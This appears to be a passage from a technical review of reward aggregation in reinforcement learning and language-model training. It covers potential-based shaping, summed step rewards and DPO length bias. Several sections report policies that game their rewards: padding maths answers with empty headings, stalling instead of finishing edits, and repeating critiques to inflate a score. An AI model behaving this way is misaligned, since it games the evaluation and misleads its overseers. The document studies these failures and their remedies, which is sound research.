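A method that learned rewards from preferences did well in some runs and no better than chance in others. It compared stretches of behaviour of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tests, so the comparisons gave it no information. The learned reward kept whatever values it started with, and those values determined whether the agent stayed or left. This is a practical example, in about the simplest task possible, of Knox and colleagues' point that the zero of a learned reward is arbitrary.

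### A challenge from standard control tasks

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, questioned how common survival bias is. The study compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. With GAIL and a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the positive logarithmic reward reached at least 91% of the expert's score in every task. The neutral reward scored close to zero for three walking or hopping robots (Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) and reached 32% of the expert's score for a fourth (BipedalWalker). The negative reward failed for all four.

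The pattern fits the theory better than Wang's conclusion suggests. In those four tasks a fall ends the episode, so survival bias encourages the agent to stay in the episode, which is most of what the expert does. In the other two tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode has the same length, so the bias has no effect, and positive, negative and neutral rewards all worked. None of the six tasks requires the agent to finish early, and Kostrikov and colleagues and Jena and colleagues found that positive rewards fail in tasks that do.

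The neutral reward's failures are a problem for Jena and colleagues, whose proof assumes a perfect discriminator that gives rewards of 1 and −1 equally often. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described how, early in training with the same formula, the discriminator easily identifies the unskilled new policy, so nearly all rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. The learning algorithm also matters, since the neutral reward did very well on BipedalWalker when Wang switched to one that reuses stored experience.

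A positive reward did not guarantee success even in the survival tasks. One of Wang's formulas gave every action a reward of at least 1, however much the action differed from the expert's. It failed on Ant and reached 24% of the expert's score on Walker2d, possibly because such a large reward for any action hides the differences between actions.

### Rewards that cancel along a path

Ng and colleagues took a different route and asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Adding such rewards to guide learning is called shaping. Their answer was potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, for example a higher number the closer the state is to the goal. A move from state s to state s' then earns the extra reward

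F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The extra rewards cancel when added up. Take a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. With the usual discounting, the shaping rewards along it sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

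γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

This expression depends on the route only through its length and its last state. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every path from the same start, whatever its length. The shaping reward then adds the same number to every policy's return, so it cannot change which policy is best. Without discounting, a lap that returns to its starting point earns Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0 in shaping reward, which leaves only the original reward for the moves.

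In Klassen's line of four positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and 9 again at the goal. A move forward between positions still adds 3 to the reward, but a move back now subtracts 3.

| Ride from the first position, γ = 1 | Original reward | Bonus for moving forward only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten laps forward and back, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

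Potential-based shaping adds 9 to the original total in both rows, so the laps still lower the total by 20, as they did before shaping. With the forward bonus alone, the laps raise the total by 10.

The bonus in the middle column has the same flaw as Randløv and Alstrøm's reward, because it adds every rise in potential without subtracting any fall. If a policy can lose some potential without a penalty elsewhere and then regain it, it earns that amount on every lap. A designer may still not want to penalise backtracking, for instance if the agent must turn round to fetch a key. Rewarding the agent only when it exceeds its best progress so far prevents the loop without penalising backtracking. This reward is itself potential-based, with Φ equal to the best progress so far, provided the state includes that value.

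Subgoals also require a record of what the agent has done. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, with a potential that rose with each flag. The state recorded which flags the agent had collected, so it could not earn the shaping reward for the same flag twice. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the targets reappeared, and the agent earned their full value each time it hit them.

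### What the guarantee requires

The potential at the end of an episode matters most when the episode can end in several ways. Klassen's goal has a potential of 9, which does no harm in the example because every ride ends there and receives the same 9. But suppose the rider can also fall off, the fall gives a reward of −1 like any other move, and the potential then stays at its last value. Under the original reward, falling at once earns −1 and riding to the fourth position before falling earns −4. With shaping, the first total is still −1 but the second becomes 5, which reverses their order. Setting the potential to 0 after a fall restores the original totals. A time limit can cause the same distortion by stopping the episode wherever the agent is.

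Chen et al. and Ma et al. deliberately give credit for partial progress even when an attempt fails. This changes the objective, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not apply to their schemes.

Without discounting, the guarantee also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end. With discounting, F must use the same γ as the return. If a designer uses Φ(s') − Φ(s) while γ is 0.99, a step forward that raises Φ by 3 adds 3 to the return, but stepping back immediately afterward subtracts only 2.97, because the later loss is discounted. Each loop therefore produces a small net gain in shaping reward.

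Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended this result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. The Delta mechanism, a later method for language models, applies the same cancellation to step scores.

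Potential-based shaping preserves the original objective but cannot replace a missing one. DeepMind (2020) described the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, but the agent had no separate reward for finishing the race. If OpenAI had replaced the target scores with potential-based rewards, which cancel out, every route would have earned the same total, and training would not have favored the finish line over the lagoon.

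The practical benefit of potential-based shaping is faster learning, since the agent gets feedback before it first reaches the goal. A good potential approximates the return that the best policy would get from each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora studied several algorithms that keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. He proved that a learner whose estimates start at the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, but that the potential-based form was much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards, which is hard to get right for the balancing bicycle.

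## Summed process rewards in language models: repeated and empty steps

Summing step scores gives a language model the same opportunity as Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, because it can keep collecting reward without getting closer to an answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented what a small model did with it. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths questions. Their algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far one update can move the policy. An answer with K steps earned

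r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + 5 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0),

where each r is a PRM's score between 0 and 1. A further penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. With these weights, six steps scored at 0.9 earn more than a correct answer.

Before any training, the model solved 24.90% of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. After one pass through the training questions with the summed scores, it solved only 11.16%. Further passes lowered its accuracy more, and its answers grew longer in both tokens and steps. When the team trained it on the success reward alone, it reached 30.58%.

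One sample shows how reward diverged from accuracy. The question asked for the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15. The answer opened with steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", with no working under them. The first five of these headings scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each and together earned 4.78, almost as much as a correct answer. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The answer's total return was 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps.

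The way the team labelled the PRM's training data helps explain the high scores. They used Monte Carlo estimation with eight completions by a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and counted a step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. An empty heading seldom stops a capable model from solving the problem, so it usually counts as correct. The PRM learned to judge whether a solution was still on track, and because its scores were summed, the policy received more reward for every step the PRM judged to be on track.

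Using a learned reward model did not by itself cause the collapse. When Gao and colleagues combined the success reward with a learned outcome model's single score for the whole answer, accuracy was 30.57% and answers stayed about as long as with the success reward alone. Cheng and colleagues later also saw training collapse with summed step scores.

### Penalising or averaging the repetition

Gao and colleagues also tested reward rules on solutions they had padded themselves. In one example, they started with a correct solution to a problem about a boy who shares 220 baseball cards with his brothers. They made three padded versions: one added empty steps such as "Step done." at the end, one repeated a middle step, and one repeated the closing sentence, which gives the answer as 110. They then compared each version's return with the original's.

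Plain summing strongly favoured the versions with empty steps and with a repeated middle step. So did a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from every step's score, because any filler step that scores more than the penalty still raises the total. Length normalisation divides each step's score by the number of steps, which turns the sum into a mean. It failed on the third version, where enough repetitions of the closing sentence gave the padded solution a higher reward than the original. This is expected, since adding any step that scores above the current average raises the mean.

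A different normalisation failed more slowly in training. It subtracted the average step score and divided by the standard deviation, following earlier work on the DeepSeekMath model. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes through the data, fell sharply from the third, and ended at 12.36% after the fifth. Centring the scores gives below-average steps negative rewards, but easy steps that score above average still add to the total. The collapse also shows that good results early in training can be misleading.

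### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, sets a threshold η and replaces each score by

min(r − η, 0).

A step that scores at or above the threshold gets zero reward, and a step below it gets a negative reward, so the policy cannot raise the total by adding good-looking steps.

The second repair, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. For an answer with K steps, step k earns

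- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ if k is less than K − 1,
- rₖ if k is K − 1,
- 0 if k is K, since the success reward already covers the last step.

When these rewards are added, the scores of steps 2 to K − 1 cancel, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last step's score doesn't appear. The sum is r₁, which is at most 1 regardless of the number of steps. The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping harmless, though Delta subtracts the next step's score, while shaping subtracts the previous one.

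The difference matters because PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onward, so the policy doesn't learn from the total alone. The table shows this credit for the earlier four-step example, which has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 and a mistake in step three. The table uses η = 0.8 and leaves out the success reward.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (mistake) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
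| Plain sum | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Clip | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the early steps get the most credit only because more steps follow them. Clip penalises the two correct opening steps for the later mistake. Under Delta, each step before the last is credited with its own score, which Gao and colleagues proved holds in general. Applying Clip and then Delta penalises only the faulty step.

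Delta on its own can still favour filler steps, even though it bounds the total process reward. Suppose the policy has finished its reasoning and can either state the answer or first insert a filler step that scores 0.95. Stating the answer earns only the success reward, while the filler step earns the success reward plus 0.95 if the policy then answers correctly. The filler also lowers the previous step's reward by 0.95, which keeps the total constant, but PPO doesn't count that loss against the filler. The update can therefore favour adding another easy step at each point, by a margin of up to 1, compared with a reward of 5 for a correct answer. Applying Clip before Delta removes this advantage because the filler step's process reward is then at most zero.

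### How much the repaired scores added

Both repairs kept training stable for five passes. The table gives MATH accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token and when it samples its answers.

| Reward | Most likely tokens | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + summed scores, after 1 pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success + normalised scores, after 2 passes | 29.66% | 27.14% |
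| Success + normalised scores, after 5 passes | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Success + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The best repair beats the success reward by 0.86 percentage points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. An accuracy near 31% on that many problems has a sampling error of about 0.65 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

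Results from five other models strengthen the evidence for a small benefit. Across all six models, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding Clip and Delta changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points when the model always chose the most likely token, with an average gain of about 0.4. Sampled accuracy rose for every model, by 1.2 points on average. Clip and Delta prevented a collapse of almost 20 points, but the PRM then added little to what the policy learned from the success reward.

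### Does Clip invite truncation?

Clip never gives a positive reward, so it resembles the negative rewards that teach an agent to end an episode early. Stopping after step two of the example earns 0, and so does correcting step three. The success reward encourages the policy to finish, but how strongly depends on the problem. If the policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem, finishing adds 2.5 on average. If the chance is 5%, finishing adds only 0.25, while five more steps with an expected penalty of 0.1 each would subtract 0.5, so the policy would earn more by stopping.

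Accuracy under Clip shows no sign of this. It was 0.28 points lower than under the success reward when the policy always chose the most likely token, and 1.35 points higher when it sampled tokens. But giving up on problems the policy almost never solves would barely affect accuracy, and Gao and colleagues published no step counts for the Clip runs.

The closest evidence comes from *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of penalising length in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. A fixed penalty on every step cut the average answer from 6,613 tokens to 2,930, but average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 45.7% to 42.7%. Accuracy fell by 2 points on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, and by more than 7 points on the much harder 2024 AIME competition. So a fixed penalty per step can make a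 policy leave out work it needs, especially on hard problems. Clip should do this less because it doesn't penalise steps that score above the threshold. How much less depends on how often the PRM underrates sound steps in difficult solutions.

### Paying for progress

Clip and Delta start from scores for how good a solution looks and limit how those scores accumulate. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a step's reward as the change it makes in the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The models that predict this change are called process advantage verifiers.

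Let Vₖ be the chance of success after step k. Each step's reward is the change Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁, so the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and an answer with n steps earns Vₙ − V₀ in total. Vₙ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and V₀ is the same for every answer to a given question. Restating the problem doesn't change the chance of success, so it earns nothing. Under the labels that Gao and colleagues used, by contrast, the same sentence counts as correct each time it appears. The cancellation requires consistent estimates. If a model predicts each change separately, its errors may not cancel, and the policy can earn more reward by repeating a step the model overrates.

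The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues used a separate model, the prover, because progress measured with the policy itself adds nothing to the training signal from the outcome reward. The prover also must not be too strong, since a model that can recover from any step is about as likely to succeed after a bad step as after a good one. In their experiments, reinforcement learning with these rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than training with an outcome reward model and reached more than 6% higher accuracy. That is a larger benefit than Gao and colleagues got from Clip and Delta, although the two teams used different models and baselines.

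Li and colleagues use the policy's own confidence as the measure of progress. After each step they compute ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the correct answer, given the reasoning so far. The step then earns

Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ).

Under the best-so-far rule, a step is rewarded only for the amount by which it raises ℓ above its previous high. Suppose ℓ starts at −3.0 and moves to −2.0, −2.6, −1.9 and −1.9. The four steps receive 1.0, 0, 0.1 and 0. A rule that rewarded every rise would give the third step 0.7, so a policy could collect extra reward by lowering ℓ and raising it again. Under the best-so-far rule, the total is the highest value of ℓ minus its starting value, which is 1.1 here. It can't exceed 3.0, because a log-probability can't rise above zero.

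The policy also has little control over what counts as a step. Li and colleagues divided the reasoning into segments of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 per answer, so splitting a thought over several lines creates no extra steps to reward. When they divided it at every sentence instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 79.3%.

To check that the scores track useful work, the team deleted single steps from 570 correct solutions and let the model continue from there. Deleting a high-scoring step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-scoring one.

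The method adjusts these rewards before they reach the policy. When a correct answer is longer than the median correct answer to the same question, the full method subtracts a length penalty from each step's reward, and most of the penalty falls on steps that add little confidence. Li and colleagues then subtract the average step reward of the correct answers and divide by the standard deviation. Without the length penalty, this average can't be negative, so an idle step's adjusted reward is zero or less. Each token's credit is the sum of the adjusted rewards of the steps still to come, so a long idle ending lowers the credit of the tokens before it. The step rewards affect only correct answers and have 0.3 times the weight of the outcome.

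| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Outcome + length penalty on the whole answer | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Progress rewards only | 40.9% | 5,205 |
| Outcome + progress rewards | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Outcome + progress rewards + weighted length penalty | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Training on progress rewards alone made the model less accurate than it was without training, so even a bounded progress reward had to be combined with an outcome reward. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 77.6% and ordinary outcome training scored 77.4%. The main gain at that size was shorter answers, which averaged 4,324 tokens instead of 6,975.

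A much simpler experiment shows how well partial credit can work when the grader has the solution. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The untrained model solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for the correct answer alone raised this to 10.2%, and adding partial credit for five milestones raised it to 92.2%. A fixed list of milestones leaves a policy little to gain from repetition, but few tasks come with such a list. When the team first trained the model to avoid the right answer, partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, but the model still never solved the problem.

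### An editing agent that stopped delivering

Policies have also padded their work under rules that never sum step scores. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. Each task was to select shots, order them, trim them into a rough cut, or finish the sound and transitions. In each turn, the agent could inspect footage or run tools. One language model scored the finished edit, and another scored every turn as −1, 0 or +1.

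The algorithm was GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, here eight. Zhao and colleagues gave the tokens of turn t the advantage

A = A(outcome) + λ × A(turn t), with λ = 0.5.

The outcome part is how many standard deviations the attempt's final score is from the average across attempts. The turn part is the same measure for the judge's score on this turn, compared with the other attempts' scores at the same turn number. No turn receives credit for later turns, so adding turns doesn't build up a larger return.

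The agent's runs got longer anyway. After 50 updates, the judge's scores were still rising, while the outcome reward had been falling since about update 30. The table compares this training run with an outcome-only run and a third in which the team reduced λ to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Overall score | Turns | Tool calls | Runs that exhausted a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
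| Outcome only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + turn scores, fixed λ | 0.334 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + turn scores, λ reduced to 0 | 0.447 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Late in training with the fixed weight, the agent kept gathering evidence and often did not commit to a result. Its score on shot selection fell to 0.482, about what it would have got by selecting every available shot.

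A possible reason is that the judge gave +1 for new information about the task but 0 for routine file operations, and producing a valid file was not enough for credit. Suppose seven attempts are still inspecting footage at turn 30 and score 1, while the eighth writes its final file and scores 0. The eighth score is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so with λ at 0.5 that turn loses about 1.2, more than it would gain from an outcome one standard deviation above average. Comparing attempts turn by turn can therefore discourage finishing, even though no scores are summed. The judge's rule against repetition applied only when the agent ran an identical command with matching output for three turns in a row and the work was clearly redundant.

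Turn scores did help on the longest task, which was finishing the sound and transitions. The fixed weight raised the score from 0.201 to 0.239, and the decreasing weight raised it to 0.293. The untrained agent's attempts mixed good and bad turns far more on this task than on the others, with 17% of turns judged positive and 36% negative. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so there was more for a turn score to correct. The team ran each type of training once and evaluated the result four times, so the smaller differences could vary from run to run.

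### A critic that repeated itself

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports padding in a model trained to evaluate other models' answers. The model read two answers to a question, wrote critiques of them and picked the one it judged better. A correct pick earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critiques resembled a human reviewer's. The bonus was a single score for the whole response, so this reward also contained no sum over steps.

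The team first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. An extra critique can raise recall but never lower it, and the model learned to write far too many. On 49 critiques the team labelled by hand, recall had been the most accurate measure they tried, agreeing with the labels 94% of the time, but that accuracy on existing critiques was weak evidence of how well it would work as a training target.

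They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's critiques that match a human point. In long training runs, the model then began repeating identical critiques, and its responses became excessively long. The bonus rose while the reward for picking correctly declined.

Repetition may have raised the reward because precision is averaged over critiques. Suppose the human made two points and the model writes three critiques, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the model repeats the matching critique three more times and the grader counts every copy, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57, because the copies dilute the two unmatched critiques within a single score. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grader to check for repeated arguments first. They don't report how often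 the problem occurred, so their account shows that a bounded bonus can be exploited, but not how badly.

### Step rewards that shortened episodes

By contrast, step rewards made episodes shorter as success increased in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, iStar, trained 7-billion-parameter agents for a simulated online shop and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Averaged over three training runs, success rose from 77.4% with outcome rewards alone to 86.5% in the shop, and from 86.3% to 91.7% in Sokoban.

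The PRM in iStar is a second language model. The team trains it on pairs of attempts, one better than the other, so that it makes the better attempt more likely. An action's reward is

β × (log of the PRM's probability for the action − log of the old policy's probability),

where β sets the scale. Liu and colleagues subtract the average of all step rewards in a group of attempts, divide by the standard deviation and add the result to the outcome advantage. Each action receives credit only for its own step reward.

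These rewards don't guarantee a positive amount for filler, unlike those from a PRM that outputs probabilities, which are above zero for nearly every step. When the old policy chooses the actions, the average reward at any point is −β times a measure of how far the two models differ. That measure is never negative, so an extra action receives zero or less on average, before any centring.

The way the team combined the rewards also affected success in the shop. In an ablation with one run per version, the full method reached 89.1% success and outcome rewards alone reached 76.6%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, and rewarding single tokens instead of whole actions gave 82.0%.

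Centring and crediting each action separately can't fully explain the success, because the trailer-editing agent was also trained with both. One difference is that iStar compares the final action with all the steps in the group, while the editing agent's training compared it only with turns at the same position.

Another difference is that the editing agent's judge followed fixed rules for judging good work, while iStar's PRM keeps learning from the current policy's better and worse attempts. If padded attempts start to fail, the PRM should learn to associate padding with worse attempts and reward it less. Results from Wang and colleagues give some support for this explanation. The model they trained to predict the critique bonus became steadily less accurate during training when they froze it, but stayed accurate when they kept updating it. However, the tasks also differ, and neither team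 tested a fixed and an updated scorer on the same agent.

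## Summed or averaged token rewards from preferences and teacher models

Human preferences usually cover whole answers. A person picks the better of two answers, so a method that assigns a reward to every token must divide that single judgement among hundreds of tokens. The aggregation rule shapes this division before any policy trains on the token rewards.

### Dividing one judgement among many tokens

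Yang and colleagues train a reward model that gives each token a score between 0 and 1. A rule combines the token scores of answer A into a total e(A), and the model predicts that people prefer A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(e(B) − e(A))).

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Training adjusts the token scores to make the choices people actually made more probable.

In the earlier example of a 5-token and a 15-token text whose tokens all score 1, summing gives a predicted probability above 99.99% that people prefer the longer text, whatever its quality. Averaging gives 50%. If people preferred the shorter text, its tokens must score more than three times as high, on average, as those of the longer text for the sum to match that preference. With averaging, they only have to score higher. When people preferred the longer text, summing lets the model improve its prediction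 by raising every token's score by the same amount, without separating good tokens from bad ones.

The soft maximum is meant to let one excellent token give a whole text a high reward, and the soft minimum is meant to let one bad token give it a low reward. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the soft maximum also tends to favour longer texts, and the soft minimum shorter ones.

Yang and colleagues compared the four rules on news summaries. They trained a small language model, T5-small, to imitate reference summaries, and weighted each token by its share of the summary's total reward. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference, on two collections of news articles.

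| Rule used to learn the token rewards | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| No token rewards | 38.88 | 31.79 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |

The average beat the sum by 0.24 and 0.35 points, which is more than the variation between three training runs. Using token rewards at all made a bigger difference, since even the sum gained about 1.5 to 1.8 points over ordinary training. The soft maximum did worst, probably because a summary can contain a few good keywords and still be poor.

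In a second task, the policy wrote five-token prompts that help another model classify texts. Because the length is fixed, the sum and the average are equivalent. On news topics, where a single word such as "Category" can account for most of a prompt's effect, the soft maximum reached 83.3% accuracy and the average reached 82.8%. On film reviews, the soft maximum reached 91.2% and the average 92.6%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

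Neither task tests whether a policy learns to pad, because the policy imitates fixed summaries in the first and cannot choose the length in the second. There is one hint of padding, though. When Yang and colleagues required prompts of 20 tokens, the policy filled them with repetition, in one case writing "Movie" seven times in a row, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 80.9%. Their training rule credited each token only with its own reward, so the policy could fill the remaining places with a word that had scored well once.

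In January 2025 the team reported a follow-up that used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored meaningful segments of text because the team had come to see single tokens as too fine a unit. With these dense rewards, the model won 49.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries with a language model as judge, compared with 36.6% when it was trained with a single reward per answer.

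### The sum inside DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It starts from the usual objective of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, restate the derivation. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy π under a reward r is

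π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which turns the remaining term into a sum over tokens:

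β × [log(π/π_ref) for token 1 + log(π/π_ref) for token 2 + …].

DPO therefore trains the policy as its own reward model.

These log-ratios can be negative, so summing them does not automatically give longer answers higher scores the way summing a PRM's probabilities does. But the same change per token shifts the reward of the longer answer in a pair more, whichever answer people preferred. With β at 0.1, raising every token's log-ratio by 0.02 adds 1.0 to the reward of a 500-token answer and only 0.2 to that of a 100-token answer.

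*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the effects of pairs with a longer preferred answer and pairs with a longer rejected answer don't balance out. When the preferred answer is longer, DPO makes a long answer more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO makes that particular answer less likely, but this does not mean the policy will start writing short ones.

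*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports early measurements of the effect. On one dialogue and one summarisation dataset, models trained with DPO wrote answers that were on average much longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Many were longer than anything typical of the data, so the policy had extrapolated a preference for length instead of copying the preferred answers. Answers were even longer with a smaller β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

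The paper's fix, R-DPO, adds a multiple of the length difference between the two answers inside the loss. When the preferred answer is longer, this length term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. With R-DPO, answers grew only slightly longer.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

A more common repair is to average. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward:

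r(x, y) = (β/n) × log π(y|x),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. They also require the preferred answer to win by a set margin.

To test the division by n, they removed it and trained on summed log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, and in classic reinforcement learning such rewards teach an agent to end the episode early. Here the models instead wrote long, repetitive text. In most cases the division made answers shorter, by up to 25%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that can correct win rates for length, one 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 21.5% with the division and 11.9% without it.

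Preference training works on fixed answers and changes their scores. Suppose the preferred answer has 20 tokens, the rejected one has 10, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The sums are −20 and −10. For the preferred answer's sum to exceed −10, the policy must raise its tokens above −0.5 on average, so training inflates the probability of long answers to make up for their length. If the log-probabilities are averaged instead, both answers start at −1, and any small rise for the preferred answer is enough.

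This test isn't conclusive evidence against DPO's sum, because DPO keeps the reference model. Long answers tend to have low probability under both models, so taking the ratio of the two probabilities removes much of the disadvantage of length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability under the trained model. It was 0.82 for the undivided sum, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

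Answer length does not clearly separate DPO from SimPO either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 1,899 characters on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. Gemma-2-9B-it went from 1,571 to 1,833 under SimPO. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so SimPO's higher win rates are not evidence that it writes shorter answers. They also warn that without a reference model a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates, although they did not see this after careful tuning.

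Length-normalised DPO is a closer comparison because it keeps the reference model and changes only the sum to a mean. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits it with more concise answers and steadier training. The method has become a common choice. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it to compare preference datasets across eight models, and the technical report *Limite 1B* (November 2026) adopts it because summed rewards make the gap between two answers depend partly on length.

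Averaging also changes how close the policy stays to the reference model. Both of these works mostly set β to 5, whereas Meng and colleagues tuned it between 0.01 and 0.1 for ordinary DPO. Dividing by length makes a β of 5 equivalent to 0.05 per token in a 100-token answer and 0.01 in a 500-token answer, so longer answers are tied less closely to the reference model.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) objects to averaging on these grounds and one more. In its tests, length normalisation significantly lowered scores on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test conversations. It attributes this to the policy maximising the average reward per token at the expense of the answer's total reward. This concern is reasonable when a good answer needs many useful but unremarkable tokens. However, limitations of the two benchmarks weaken the evidence. Meng and colleagues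 suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer answers because it has no length penalty, and they found that MT-Bench scores differ little between methods.

Theory also leaves open which length correction is better. *DPO Unchained* (2025) fits length correction into a general account of how people choose. One measure of distance between distributions leads to dividing the log-probability by length, and another leads to adding a term that grows with length, similar to the one in R-DPO.

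### Longer answers because of the labels

The sum may not be the main reason that DPO lengthens answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the preference data: people prefer longer answers and reward models score them higher, even at equal quality, so the preferred answers are systematically longer and DPO makes them more likely.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this with 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. Their method, BA-DPO, keeps DPO's summed log-ratios but adds a bias parameter to the predicted preference whenever one answer is that much longer. The parameter can account for the annotators' preference for longer answers without the policy having to learn it. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen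 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | 0.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 288.6 | 309.7 |
| DPO | 384.5 | 378.2 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias parameter | 341.3 | 343.9 |
| R-DPO | 310.8 | 317.4 |
| SamPO | 420.9 | 382.8 |

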